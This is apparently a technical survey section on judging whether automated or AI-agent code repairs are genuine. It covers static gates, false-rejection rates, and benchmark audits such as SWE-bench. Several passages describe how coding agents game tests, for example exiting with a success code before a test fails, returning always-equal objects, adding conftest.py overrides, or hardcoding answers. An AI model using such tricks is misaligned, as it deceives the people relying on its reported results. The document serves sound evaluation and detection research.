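Zheng and colleagues count these patches as correct in their audit because they work on expected input, and San2Patch's six are among a total of only 17 correct patches. Whether the patches are superficial depends on what users need from the program when a file is damaged. A video player can reasonably skip a damaged frame, but a program that restores backups should report that part of the backup is missing.

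CodeMechanic takes the opposite approach and stops the whole program when a pointer is out of range. It identifies which pointer left which block of memory and inserts a guard just before the access to trigger the shutdown. Zheng and colleagues present this as a temporary measure that replaces a possible security hole with a visible shutdown while a developer finds the cause. They audited its 51 plausible patches and judged 34 correct. Some of the others had guards that allowed too small a range and would stop the program on valid input.

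However, the shutdown may be less visible than intended. The guards that Zheng and colleagues show in their paper call `exit(0)`, so a test script that checks only the exit code, such as the libtiff scripts in the GenProg experiments, would record a pass.

A static check cannot distinguish any of the three systems' guards from ordinary bounds checks. A rule could separate guards that stop the program from guards that return or continue, but careful C code contains many of both.

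### Legitimate broad handlers

Some programs need to keep running after an error that nobody predicted. A worker that processes a queue of jobs is a typical example:

```python
for job in queue:
    try:
        job.run()
    except Exception:
        log.exception("job %s failed", job.id)
```

Without the handler, one bad job would stop all the jobs behind it. Web servers and schedulers have similar loops. If the reported bug is that a malformed job brings down the worker, this patch is the right repair, even though the check would flag it for adding a new, broad and silent handler around a call from the traceback. But if the reported bug is that jobs with seconds in their durations fail, the same patch leaves those jobs undone. The code is identical in both cases, so only the issue can show whether the defect is the error itself or its effect on the worker.

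Programs that load plug-ins have a similar problem. A text editor can't list the exceptions that other people's extensions might raise, so it catches all of them where it calls an extension, then disables the extension or shows a message.

Catching every exception is also reasonable in clean-up code. When a program deletes a temporary file after an earlier failure, an error from the deletion could hide the original error. Other clean-up handlers undo a half-finished database change and then re-raise the original exception, so they are not silent and the check doesn't flag them. Pylint's advice on bare handlers allows for both logging and clean-up of this kind.

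Optional imports are a milder case, since a narrow handler nearly always works. In the example in Pylint's documentation, a program tries to import a module that exists only on some platforms, and sets the name to `None` if the import fails. A bare `except:` would also make the program treat the module as absent when it is present but a bug in it raises an error during loading. Catching only `ImportError` leaves most such bugs visible.

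Like the exception patch for `total_minutes`, the code that Ruff flagged for Willison has a broad handler that returns a constant. The flagged code is harmless because the function tests whether something works, so `False` is a true answer when it doesn't. For `total_minutes`, 0 is a possible duration, so a caller can't tell whether it is a real result or the handler's default. A checker could rank its flags by whether the function also returns the default in normal operation and what the value means there. That would require information about the function's purpose, which the syntax tree doesn't contain.

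How often legitimate handlers cause false alarms will depend on the kind of program. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting*, used a checker that looks for silently swallowed exceptions, among other things. The checker raised no flags on 158 reference solutions. These were scripts for chip-design software, and such scripts probably need worker loops and plug-in boundaries less than a web server does.

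## Combining the checks into a rule for counting repairs

A gate combines the flags from the three checks with the test results to give each patch one verdict. The rule it uses can change a tool's reported success rate by several percentage points.

### From patch to verdict

```text
before = findings of the checks on the unrepaired code

for each patch:
    restore the recorded tests and settings, add any updated tests
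    run the tests
    if the expected tests did not all run:   "undetermined"
    if any required test failed:             "not repaired"

    after = findings of the checks on the changed code
    if a check crashed or skipped a file:    "undetermined"

    new = after, minus the findings already in before
    if new is empty:                         "repaired"
    otherwise:                               reject, refer or record
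```

The subtraction matters most when the gate uses an ordinary linter, which examines one version of the code at a time. Suppose `report.py` has an old `except Exception: pass` on line 40 and a genuine repair adds three lines above it. The handler is now on line 43, so a gate that matched findings by line number would treat it as new. Matching by rule, function and code text avoids this. The gate should also subtract findings one for one, because removing every match would hide a second, identical handler that the patch added to the same function.

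*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which small language models review patches from stronger coding agents. An error can support an automatic rejection only if the patch caused it. Without that condition, static analysis rejected two correct patches in the development set, and an unrelated execution error led the reviewing model to reject four correct patches out of five.

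The "undetermined" verdict is needed because a hardcoding check that can't parse a file may report no findings, just as it would for a clean patch. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that reported a pass for checks it had never run, because it counted violations and an empty set of cases contains none. Its developers added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and made the gate compare the number of cases it evaluated with the number it should have evaluated. They also recommend testing any gate on an input where every case fails. For a repair gate, that could be a batch containing only patches like the special case for "1:05:00".

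*AppEval* (2026), a benchmark for repairing mobile apps, similarly doesn't count a skipped or empty test selection as a pass. It excludes tasks with unresolved infrastructure errors from the success rate, under a policy fixed before the evaluation. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since a test phone can go offline for reasons unrelated to the repair tool. But the exclusion is safe only if the patch didn't cause the error. Some of GenProg's patches crashed the PHP interpreter that ran the tests, and excluding those attempts would have raised its score.

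### What to do with a flagged patch

Automatic rejection takes almost no effort per patch, and the same patch gets the same verdict whenever it is checked against the same version of the rules. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents an agent that fixes static-analysis warnings and automatically rejects a patch unless the project builds, the target warning has disappeared, no new warning has appeared and all the tests pass. The agent receives the reasons for a rejection and can try again.

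CodeCureAgent's rule is close to the gate above, but it uses general warnings instead of the three checks. It could miss superficial fixes that edit tests, because the agent may change a failing test if it decides that the expected result is wrong. No published repair evaluation seems to require both that the tests pass and that none of the three checks flags the patch.

Referring a flagged patch to a reviewer can save a genuine repair that an automatic rule would reject. The reviewer can read the issue and check whether 65 is a hardcoded answer or a required constant. This takes time, and the result depends on the reviewer. In Guo and colleagues' system, the automatic stages decided 36 of 121 patches and left 85 to a small language model, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. Human reviewers are a better choice for disputed flags, although they often disagree.

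A third option is to count the patch as before and publish the flags beside the score, so that readers can compare the score with earlier results. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) does this for 136 attempts at tasks in which the developer's repair removed code. Of these, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, and 57 (41.9%) also removed the code that the developer had removed. The lower figure may understate the true success rate, since a valid repair could keep that code.

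Reporting separate figures can also show problems that a single score hides. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested coding agents on pull requests that broke a project's rules, and counted removed features separately from repairs. Working alone, an agent using the model Fable removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs. *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks* (2025) examined Sorald, which repairs static-analysis violations in Java. Sorald introduced 2,120 new violations, and 1,962 of 8,212 tests that had passed on the original code failed on the repaired code. In 59 cases, the test expected an exception that the code no longer threw.

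Wu and colleagues propose that evaluations report uncertain judgements separately. The evaluations would also report the faults that validation detects, the share of valid patches that pass it, and its cost.

A gate can treat different flags differently. If the harness has restored the original tests, the gate only needs to record that the patch edited them. It is defensible to automatically reject program code that reads the name of the running test. Shared literals and new exception handlers are often legitimate, so they should go to a reviewer.

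### Anti-patterns in the search for a patch

*Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar rule before language models wrote patches. It defined a set of forbidden edits, called anti-patterns, and did not count a patch containing one as a repair even if the patch passed every test.

To find the patterns, they read the patches that two tools had produced for a set of C programs and compared them with the developers' fixes. One tool was GenProg. The other was SPR, which builds patches from templates, many of them changes to conditions. The researchers found 14 features that were common in wrong patches and almost absent from correct ones, and grouped them into seven rules:

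| Forbidden edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Deleting an exit point or error report | Removing a `return`, an `exit` call or an assertion |
| Deleting a control statement | Removing an `if`, a `switch` or a loop |
| Deleting the only statement in a block | Removing `ret = 1` from a block that signals failure |
| Deleting an assignment that a later `if` uses | Removing the line that stores an error code |
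| Deleting the update of a loop counter | Removing `x++` from a loop that depends on `x` |
| Inserting an early exit | Adding a `return` before a call that reports an error |
| Inserting a trivial condition | Adding `&& !(1)`, which disables a branch |

The early-exit rule would bar `if s == "1:05:00": return 65` without comparing any constants, but it would also bar a correct base case added to a recursive function.

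Both tools applied the rules before running any tests, so they didn't test forbidden candidates. The rules removed 40% of GenProg's candidates and 28% of SPR's on average. Where the original and modified tools found the same patch, the modified GenProg was 1.42 times as fast as the original, and the modified SPR was 1.69 times as fast.

The evaluation covered at least 86 defects in 12 programs. On the 49 defects from CoREBench, which the researchers hadn't used to derive the rules, SPR's output fell from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 missing patches were wrong. This is weak evidence about false rejections, though, because neither tool found a correct patch for any of these 49 defects.

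The other defects, 42 for GenProg and 37 for SPR, provide a small test. GenProg went from three correct repairs to two because the rules forbade one that deleted an `if` statement. SPR went from 12 to 13. Tan and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it was nearly identical to the developer's fix, so they may have missed some correct repairs.

The rules barely reduced the number of defects for which the tools' best patch was wrong. Across all the defects tried with each tool, that number fell from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR. When the rules blocked one wrong patch, the search usually went on to find another. A gate applied only after the search would have left those defects without a counted repair.

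A later study, *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, found that the rules reduced the plausible patches for 14 defects from 67 to 29. That is an improvement only to the extent that the missing 38 were wrong. Ghanbari (2019), in *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches*, used the seven rules as a filter after the search, which is closer to a gate. He ran three Java repair tools on 395 defects. For PraPR, the filter ranked up to 27.8% more correct patches first but discarded up to 9.3% of all the correct patches. It discarded three correct patches from SimFix and one from CapGen without improving either tool's ranking.

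### How a gate changes the success rate

Four quantities determine the effect of automatic rejection on a reported success rate:

- *p* is the share of attempts that pass the tests.
- *s* is the share of passing patches that are superficial.
- *r* is the gate's recall, the share of superficial patches that it rejects.
- *f* is its false-rejection rate, the share of genuine repairs that it rejects.

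Of the passing patches, a share 1 − *s* are genuine, and the gate accepts 1 − *f* of these. The remaining share *s* are superficial, and the gate accepts 1 − *r* of them. This gives:

```text
rate with tests only = p
true rate            = p(1 − s)
gated rate           = p[(1 − s)(1 − f) + s(1 − r)]
```

For an invented example, take 2,000 attempts with *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.05, *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.04:

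| | Genuine | Superficial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and rejected | 38 | 40 | 78 |
| Counted as repairs | 912 | 10 | 922 |

The true success rate is 47.5%, compared with 50% from the tests alone and 46.1% with the gate. The gate therefore turns an overestimate of 2.5 percentage points into an underestimate of 1.4 points. The tests alone count 50 superficial patches as repairs. Adding the gate cuts that number to 10 but excludes 38 genuine repairs, so the total number of wrong verdicts falls only from 50 to 48.

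Automatic rejection reduces the number of wrong verdicts only when more than half of the flags are right. Here, 40 of 78 are right, or 51%. That share depends heavily on how common superficial fixes are, even if the checks themselves don't change:

| Superficial share of passing patches | True rate | Gated rate | Flags that are right | Wrong verdicts, tests only | Wrong verdicts, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
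| 2% | 49.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 20 | 43 |
| 5% | 47.5% | 46.1% | 51% | 50 | 48 |
| 20% | 40.0% | 40.4% | 83% | 200 | 72 |

A gate that works well on a tool that often writes superficial fixes can therefore make the results for a better tool less accurate.

The two kinds of error cancel in the success rate when *s*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *s*)*f*. In the example, this happens if *f* is about 1.05%, so that the gate rejects 10 genuine repairs and misses 10 superficial fixes. The gated rate is then exactly 47.5%, but 20 verdicts are wrong. These errors matter to a developer who merges one of the 10 superficial fixes, or to a researcher who studies the accepted patches as examples of good repairs, though they may not matter to someone who only wants the tool's success rate.

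The gate can also make equally good tools appear to differ. Suppose two tools both have a true rate of 47.5%, but one writes more exception handlers in its genuine repairs, so the gate rejects 10% of those repairs instead of 1%. With the other values unchanged, that tool's gated rate is 43.3% and the other's is 47.5%, a gap of more than four points.

Reviewing flagged patches instead of rejecting them removes most of this error. If reviewers in the original example judged all 78 flagged patches correctly, they would restore the 38 genuine repairs, and the rate would be 48.0%. At ten minutes per patch, the review would take 13 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000 passing patches.

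Evaluators who record only flags can still estimate *s*, the true superficial share. If *q* is the share of passing patches that the checks flag, then *q* = *sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*, which rearranges to *s* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). In the example, *q* is 0.078, so *s* is 0.038/0.76, or 0.05. The estimate is sensitive to *f*. For the same *q*, a false-rejection rate of 3% gives a superficial share of 6.2%, while a rate of 5% gives 3.7%.

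Measuring *f* normally requires people to label many patches as genuine. *Decided or Open?* (2026) describes a less laborious way to estimate how often a test harness rejects correct patches. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly, apart from comments and spacing. If that fix lies entirely inside the method that the model rewrote, the copy should pass, so the share of these copies recorded as failures estimates the harness's false rejection rate. One could estimate *f* in the same way, by running the static checks on the copies and counting the flags. The estimate would probably be too low for coding agents, since their genuine repairs often contain extra tests or error handling that the developer's fix lacks.

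### Confirming a flag by running the patch

A gate can also require evidence from running the patch before it acts on a flag. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* to label solutions to programming-contest problems. They studied whether agents that cheat on tests pass the habit on to other agents.

Their lenient evaluator runs pytest in a folder that contains the agent's files. An agent can exploit it by ending the process with a successful exit code before a test fails, by returning an object that is equal to everything, or by adding a `conftest.py` that reports failures as passes. None of these tricks works on the strict evaluator, which loads the solution in a separate process without pytest, calls the function on the same inputs, and compares the text of each result with the expected answer.

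A submission counts as a confirmed hack only if it meets all of these conditions:

```text
a static detector finds one of the three tricks
and the submission passes the lenient evaluator
and the submission fails the strict evaluator
```

A match from the detector alone isn't enough, because the suspicious code may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. A disagreement between the evaluators isn't enough either, because the strict one may reject a submission for an unrelated reason. Hu and colleagues manually inspected 400 confirmed cases, half of them exit-code tricks and half `conftest.py` tricks, and agreed with every label. This is good evidence of precision for those two tricks, but it doesn't measure recall, because the sample contained no submissions that the rule had cleared.

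Hardcoded answers pass both evaluators. The special case for "1:05:00" returns a real 65, and the strict evaluator tries no other inputs. Hu and colleagues report that hardcoding accounted for most of the strict passes by their trained Qwen models. Each of the three checks therefore needs its own kind of confirming run:

| Flag | Run that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Edited test or test setting | Run the patched program with the original settings and the original or correctly updated tests |
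| Hardcoded output or special case | Try a similar input with a known answer, such as "1:06:00" |
| Suppressed exception | Try the input that used to fail and compare the result with the required value |

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar combination to repair faulty test environments. After a detector flags an agent's solution as an exploit, a repair agent tries to close the loophole. A static check first confirms that the scored assertions are intact and have no skip marks. The flagged solution must then fail in the repaired environment, while reference solutions and earlier honest attempts must still pass. If the detector flagged an honest solution by mistake, no repair can meet both conditions, provided the tests treat all valid solutions alike, so the environment stays unchanged.

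A confirming run needs a correct expected output, and a language model asked to supply one may get it wrong. Guo and colleagues kept a generated test only if it failed on the unrepaired code. Patches that still failed such a test were defective 82% of the time, and those that passed were acceptable only 30% of the time. About three quarters of all the patches were defective, so neither result added much information, and a pass in particular is a poor reason to clear a flagged patch.

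Confirmation lowers the false-rejection rate, but it also lowers recall, because some superficial fixes will pass the extra run. Suppose that in the example with 78 flags, the run confirms 30 of the 40 correct flags and 4 of the 38 false alarms. The gate then counts 966 repairs, a rate of 48.3%. It misses 20 superficial fixes instead of 10, but wrong verdicts fall from 48 to 24.

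## Genuine repairs that the checks reject

The 4% false-rejection rate in the previous section's example was invented. No published study appears to have measured the rate for a gate that combines the three checks. The closest studies counted false alarms from related rules. Their results range from all 31 flags being wrong to none of 158 correct programs being flagged.

### False alarms in three studies

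Kim and colleagues looked for reward hacking in 2,499 attempts by their FrogNano model at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Pattern-matching rules first searched each attempt's shell commands, command output, patch and claims of success, and flagged 546 attempts. Three language models then judged the flagged attempts and confirmed 31 as reward hacking by majority vote, which gives the 5.7% precision mentioned earlier.

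The rules and judges used 17 categories, many of which have nothing to do with the three checks:

| What the categories cover | Number | Can support a verdict of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened or skipped tests, patches that change only tests, changed test settings | 5 | yes |
| Narrow special cases | 1 | yes |
| Broad exception handlers | 1 | yes |
| Obtaining or searching for the developer's fix or the hidden tests | 4 | yes |
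| Any download from a code-hosting site, any look at potentially revealing history, any edit to a file that the hidden tests also change | 3 | no, they only select attempts for review |
| Unsupported claims of success, new tests that can't fail, empty patches | 3 | no |

Only the first three rows, which cover seven categories, resemble the three checks, so the 5.7% isn't an estimate of how well those checks would perform. Kim and colleagues deliberately made the rules broad because the judges would discard the false alarms.

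Many of those false alarms involved agents reading the version history. Reading old commits to find when a defect first appeared is normal debugging, but a commit made after the task's starting point may contain the fix. According to the judges' instructions, confusing the two is the most common source of false alarms. The numbers in commit messages can also be misleading. SWE-bench identifies Django tasks by pull-request number, while Django's commit messages cite tickets from a separate tracker, so a ticket with a higher number than the task may be years older.

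The three checks can also wrongly flag new regression tests and correct boundary conditions. Agents also write throwaway scripts with names like `test_*.py` to reproduce a defect, and these often contain `except Exception`. Rules that search shell commands can match those handlers, but a check that reads only the submitted patch avoids these false alarms.

A gate that rejects flagged patches could reject genuine repairs even when the judges agreed with the flag. Most of the confirmed cases involved weakened tests in files that the harness overwrites. Once the harness has restored those files, the rest of the patch may still fix the bug correctly.

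The judges agreed fairly well, with 93% overall agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.746 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). But they had been told that most flags were wrong and that a false accusation was worse than an "unclear" verdict, so they may have cleared some real hacks. They also saw only flagged attempts, so the study doesn't show how many hacks the rules missed.

#### Conflicting figures in the FrogNano study

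The paper's totals don't agree. Thirty-one of 2,499 is 1.2%, but the paper elsewhere puts the share of attempted hacks at 2.5% and at 3.07%. The 3.07% may refer to a different set of attempts. Kim and colleagues averaged their main scores over three runs of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which makes 1,500 attempts, and 46 of 1,500 is 3.07%. The paper doesn't confirm this explanation. If 3.07% applied to all 2,499 attempts, there would be about 77 hacks and the precision would be 14%, so most flags would still be wrong.

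The paper also states that no hack led to a solved task and that 0% of attempts were "effective" hacks. But its worked example, from the task django-14122, is a confirmed hack labelled "effective". The agent's patch passed the tests and differs from the developer's fix only in the wording of a comment. The rules flagged signs that the agent had obtained the fix from a hidden source.

In the rubric, "effective" means only that the behaviour could plausibly have changed the result. The example contradicts the 0% rate, but not the claim that no hack led to a solved task, since the agent might have found the fix anyway. The case has little bearing on the three checks. None of them would flag the patch, because it changes only program code and contains no suspicious constant or exception handler.

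#### Thirty-one wrong flags, and none

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a file of coding rules changes what coding agents do. Four agents worked on up to 20 small web projects, each with a sequence of three tasks. Dhuri published the design and scoring code before the main run. As part of the scoring, eight kinds of checker read the final patch from each of 168 sequences, ignoring tests, and raised 31 flags. Dhuri read each flagged line without knowing which agent had written it or under which rules, and judged every flag to be a false alarm.

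These checkers checked for ordinary coding defects, not superficial fixes. One rule was meant to catch exact comparisons of money stored as floating-point numbers, which can fail because of rounding. It raised 23 flags, 14 of them on comparisons of payment identifiers in files that contained a decimal number elsewhere. Five more were on amounts in whole cents, which are safe to compare exactly. Another rule checked for database queries built by joining strings. It raised eight flags on code that inserted a fixed constant into the query and passed all the variable values separately, which is safe.

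The checkers' whole-file exemptions reduced the number of flags from 49 to 31, but false alarms still recurred on the same projects. When one agent repeated a payments project nine times, the checkers raised at least one flag every time, whereas nine repeats of an access-control project produced none. A gate with these rules would have rejected nearly everything the agent did on the payments project and nothing on the access-control project.

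By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that a checker raised no flags on 158 reference solutions for chip-design scripting tasks. Its four rules look for calls to functions that don't exist, wrong argument names, ordinary Python values where the software needs its own types, and silently swallowed exceptions. The first three can be checked against the software's documentation without knowing what the script is for. Only the last is one of the three checks discussed here, and the result doesn't show how many solutions contained exception handlers. They describe the result as a sanity check on these solutions, not a general guarantee. They did not measure how many real errors the checker finds, and a rule that never flags anything would give the same result.

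### Why false alarms dominate when superficial fixes are rare

In the previous section's example, the gate rejected 80% of superficial fixes and 4% of genuine repairs. When one in five passing patches was superficial, 83% of the patches it rejected were superficial, but that share fell to 29% when only one in 50 was.

Confirmed hacks were even rarer in Kim and colleagues' study, at about one attempt in 80. Their rules flagged 515 (21%) of the other 2,468 attempts. The gate from the example would have done much better on the same attempts, flagging about 25 of the 31 hacks and 99 of the others, but only 20% of its flags would have been correct. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could flag no more than 1% of the attempts that weren't confirmed hacks.

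The patches in Dhuri's study apparently included no superficial fixes, so no set of rules could have had a precision above zero. The 31 flags still show that false alarms were frequent in that kind of code. If each flag was in a different patch, a gate would have rejected 18% of the 168 patches.

Rules can look much more precise when most of the patches they check are incorrect. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* applied the seven anti-pattern rules to 139 patches from earlier repair tools, most of them incorrect. The rules rejected 28 patches, of which 27 were incorrect, a precision of 96%.

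The same rules helped less when Ghanbari applied them to another configuration of PraPR, which already ranked more correct patches first. Filtering raised the number of correct patches ranked first by 8.3%, compared with 27.8% for the other configuration, but it removed just as large a share of the correct patches.

#### Choosing how strict to be

Some static detectors give each patch a score, so an evaluator can choose the score at which the gate acts. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting reward hacking while a model writes code, includes such a detector as a comparison. The detector combines 22 features of the code in a logistic regression, a statistical model that learns a weight for each feature from labelled examples. Across three groups of attempts, it caught 44% to 56% of the hacks when allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of clean attempts, 75% to 93% when allowed 1%, and 90% to 99% when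 allowed 5%.

The table applies the results for one of those groups to 1,000 passing patches.

| Genuine repairs rejected | Superficial fixes caught | Flags that are right, if 5% of patches are superficial | Wrong verdicts | Flags that are right, if 2% are superficial | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | none | – | 50 | – | 20 |
| 0.1% | 44.0% | 96% | 29 | 90% | 12 |
| 1% | 74.6% | 80% | 22 | 60% | 15 |
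| 5% | 93.6% | 50% | 51 | 28% | 50 |

With a 5% limit on false alarms, the gate catches nearly every superficial fix but is still useless or harmful. A 1% limit gives the fewest errors if 5% of patches are superficial, while the strictest limit is better if only 2% are. Real results would probably be worse, because a detector trained on labelled hacks from one set of tasks may not work as well on other projects.

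### Calibrating a gate on developers' own fixes

Before using a gate, an evaluator can measure its false rejections by running it on fixes that developers wrote. Nearly all of these should be genuine repairs, so nearly every rejection is an error.

```text
fixes = developers' fixes that pass the tests, with their test changes
split fixes into "practice" and "final", keeping each project together

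repeat:
    run the whole gate on every practice fix
    count the rejections for each rule
    read each rejected fix and record why the rule fired
    narrow the rules that rejected genuine repairs
until the remaining rejections are few or have no common cause

run the gate once on the final fixes, and report the share it rejects
run it on known superficial patches, and report the share it catches
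```

Testing whether the check for edited tests rejects genuine repairs requires keeping the developer's test changes in the patch. Benchmarks often store these separately from the program changes, and without them the check would have nothing to flag. In sympy-15809, a correct repair makes the old test wrong, so the check would flag the developer's fix once its test changes are included.

Developers also write superficial fixes, so someone has to read each rejected patch. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which patches by novice programmers overfitted to the tests, as the repair tools' patches did. If a developer special-cased one input, the rejection was correct, and the evaluator shouldn't narrow the rule to let the patch through.

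Ghanbari blames the lost repairs in his experiment on rules so coarse that many unrelated patches matched the same one. Dhuri's false alarms show how to make such rules more specific. The comparison rule could require one of the compared values to be a floating-point number, instead of looking for a decimal anywhere in the file. That would clear all 23 of its flags, provided the checker can work out the types. The query rule could use the dependence analysis described earlier and fire only when the inserted text comes from an input, which would clear the other eight false alarms.

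Neither change would have caused the checks to miss a real defect in Dhuri's study, because the study contained none. The last step of the procedure is therefore to run the gate on known superficial patches. Otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect result by narrowing every rule until it never fired.

#### How many fixes are enough

A gate that rejects no genuine fixes in a sample may still have a false-rejection rate above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no rejections among *n* independent fixes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit for *f* of roughly 3/*n*. Liu and colleagues' 158 clean solutions are consistent with a rate as high as 1.9%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 fixes with no rejections.

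The 3/*n* limit holds only if the fixes resemble the patches the gate will check and weren't used to develop the rules. Liu and colleagues refined their rules on real submissions. If those submissions were for the same 158 tasks, the checker may do worse on new tasks. Fixes from one project also provide less information than the same number from different projects, as the repeated flags on Dhuri's payments project suggest.

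Developers' fixes only partly represent the patches that a repair tool produces. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their code from the developer's fix, some by changing a different part of the program. They also report that PATCH-SIM, a filter that compares how tests run before and after a patch, rejected 16 of 194 developers' patches (8%). But when researchers applied it to the output of ten repair tools, the number of defects with a correct patch ranked first fell from 176 to 127, a drop of 28%. The two percentages measure different things, and part of the drop may have other causes, such as filtering leaving less time to search for patches. Still, an evaluator should also calibrate the gate on agents' patches that people have judged correct.

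The same trial is useful for any test an evaluator adds to the gate. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tasks for training coding models, some of which accepted wrong patches. Language models wrote new tests to block those patches, but 61.9% of the new tests failed on the developer's fix. An evaluator who added them without a trial would have rejected correct repairs on many tasks.

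### Test harnesses that reject correct patches

Parts of an evaluation other than the static gate also reject genuine repairs. *Decided or Open?* looked for exact copies of the developer's fix among patches that language models had written for Defects4J, a collection of real Java defects, and counted the copies that failed. In one published archive, 201 of 1,871 copies (10.7%) had a recorded failure.

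Most of those failures seem to be harness errors. Re-running 80 recorded failures of such copies, some with different variable names or annotations, gave a clear result for 71, of which 68 passed. Other failures in the same archive were mostly real. In a random sample from the models with the most suspect records, 147 of the 152 patches with a clear result failed again. The harness had therefore not stopped working altogether, and an evaluator could not have found the problem from the overall failure rate.

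Adding a static gate increases the number of correct patches that are wrongly rejected. If the harness wrongly fails 10.7% of correct patches and the gate independently rejects 4% of those that remain, about 14% of genuine repairs are rejected in total. The gate's wrong rejections are easier to notice because the evaluator can look up the rule that fired, while a false test failure looks the same as a real one.

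Hidden tests can also reject code that follows a defensible reading of the task. One line in Dhuri's rules file required programs to check a special key on any request that a client might send twice. The agent Codex CLI applied this rule to requests for which the task hadn't mentioned a key. Dhuri's hidden tests never sent a key, and the agent's average score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Dhuri acknowledges that the file's wording supports the agent's interpretation.

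### When a gate treats tools unequally

If an evaluation wrongly rejected the same share of every tool's repairs, the scores would be too low but the ranking would usually stay the same. However, the share can vary a lot between tools. The 10.7% in *Decided or Open?* is an average over models with very different rates. On the 51 defects for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had reproduced the developer's fix, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Most of GPT-4's false failures were recorded as compilation errors, but the study doesn't establish what caused them.

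Codex CLI's lower score in Dhuri's study is a similar case, because the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points with the same rules file and tests. The study's static checkers were more consistent across agents, raising between 0.17 and 0.23 flags per task sequence for each of the four without the rules file. That amounts to only a few flags per agent, so the study could easily have missed larger differences.

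A gate that rejects repairs over harmless habits can rank a worse tool above a better one. Some agents delete test files while tidying up, as happened in EvilGenie, and others leave every file in place. Suppose two tools each pass the tests on half of their attempts. The first tidies up, and 2% of its passing patches are superficial, so its true success rate is 49.0%. The second leaves files alone, and 5% of its passing patches are superficial, so its true rate is 47.5%. A gate catches 80% of the superficial fixes from both but rejects 8% of the first tool's genuine repairs and 1% of the second's. The earlier formula gives gated rates of 45.3% and 47.5%, which puts the worse tool first. With the other figures unchanged, the ranking reverses once the gate rejects more than about 3.4% of the first tool's genuine repairs.

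The starting snapshot prevents some of these errors. If an agent creates a test file and later deletes it, the file is in neither the first list nor the second, so the check doesn't flag it. If the agent deletes a test that was there at the start, restoring the file makes it unnecessary to reject the patch. Exception handlers and constants have no equivalent remedy. Evaluators comparing tools should read a sample of each tool's flagged patches and report its false-rejection rate separately, since an average can hide differences large enough to change the tools' ranking.

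## Superficial fixes that the checks miss, and what catches them

Many wrong patches contain nothing that a static check could flag. Yao and colleagues used their TESTJACK system to audit 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. The patches all came from agents running recent Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models. For 1,545 of them (34.4%), the audit produced a new test that the reference patch passes and the audited patch fails. Counting those patches as failures lowers the share of attempts that solved their task from 50.6% to 33.2%.

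| Benchmark | Passing patches | Refuted | Solved before the audit | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |

DeepSWE tasks accounted for 80% of the refuted patches. Many of these tasks involve adding a new feature with a long list of requirements, so there is more to overlook than in a typical bug report. SWE-bench Verified is closer to defect repair, and there the audit refuted only 7.6% of the patches, all from GPT-5.6 Sol.

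Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher share on the same benchmark. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard at the end of 2025, and the tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

The two studies tested different agents and applied different standards. Yao and colleagues refute a patch only for behaviour that the task description requires, while the SWE-ABS tests take their expected results from the reference patch. One SWE-ABS example concerns the Django code that starts the PostgreSQL client. The reference patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail if the password is a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so those 25 patches are arguably correct.

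### Hardcoding or overlooked requirements

Yao and colleagues don't say how many of the 1,545 patches involved hardcoding or tampering, which the static checks might detect, and how many simply overlooked a requirement. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of their rejected patches by hand:

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Fix that covers the main case but not the edge cases | 35 |
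| Type mismatch | 7 |
| Boundary violation | 6 |
| Off-by-one error | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

None of these categories is for hardcoding or tampering. A patch that special-cases an input could have been classified as wrong logic or an incomplete fix, so the share of hardcoded patches may not be zero. But if hardcoding or tampering had been common, the researchers would probably have given it its own category.

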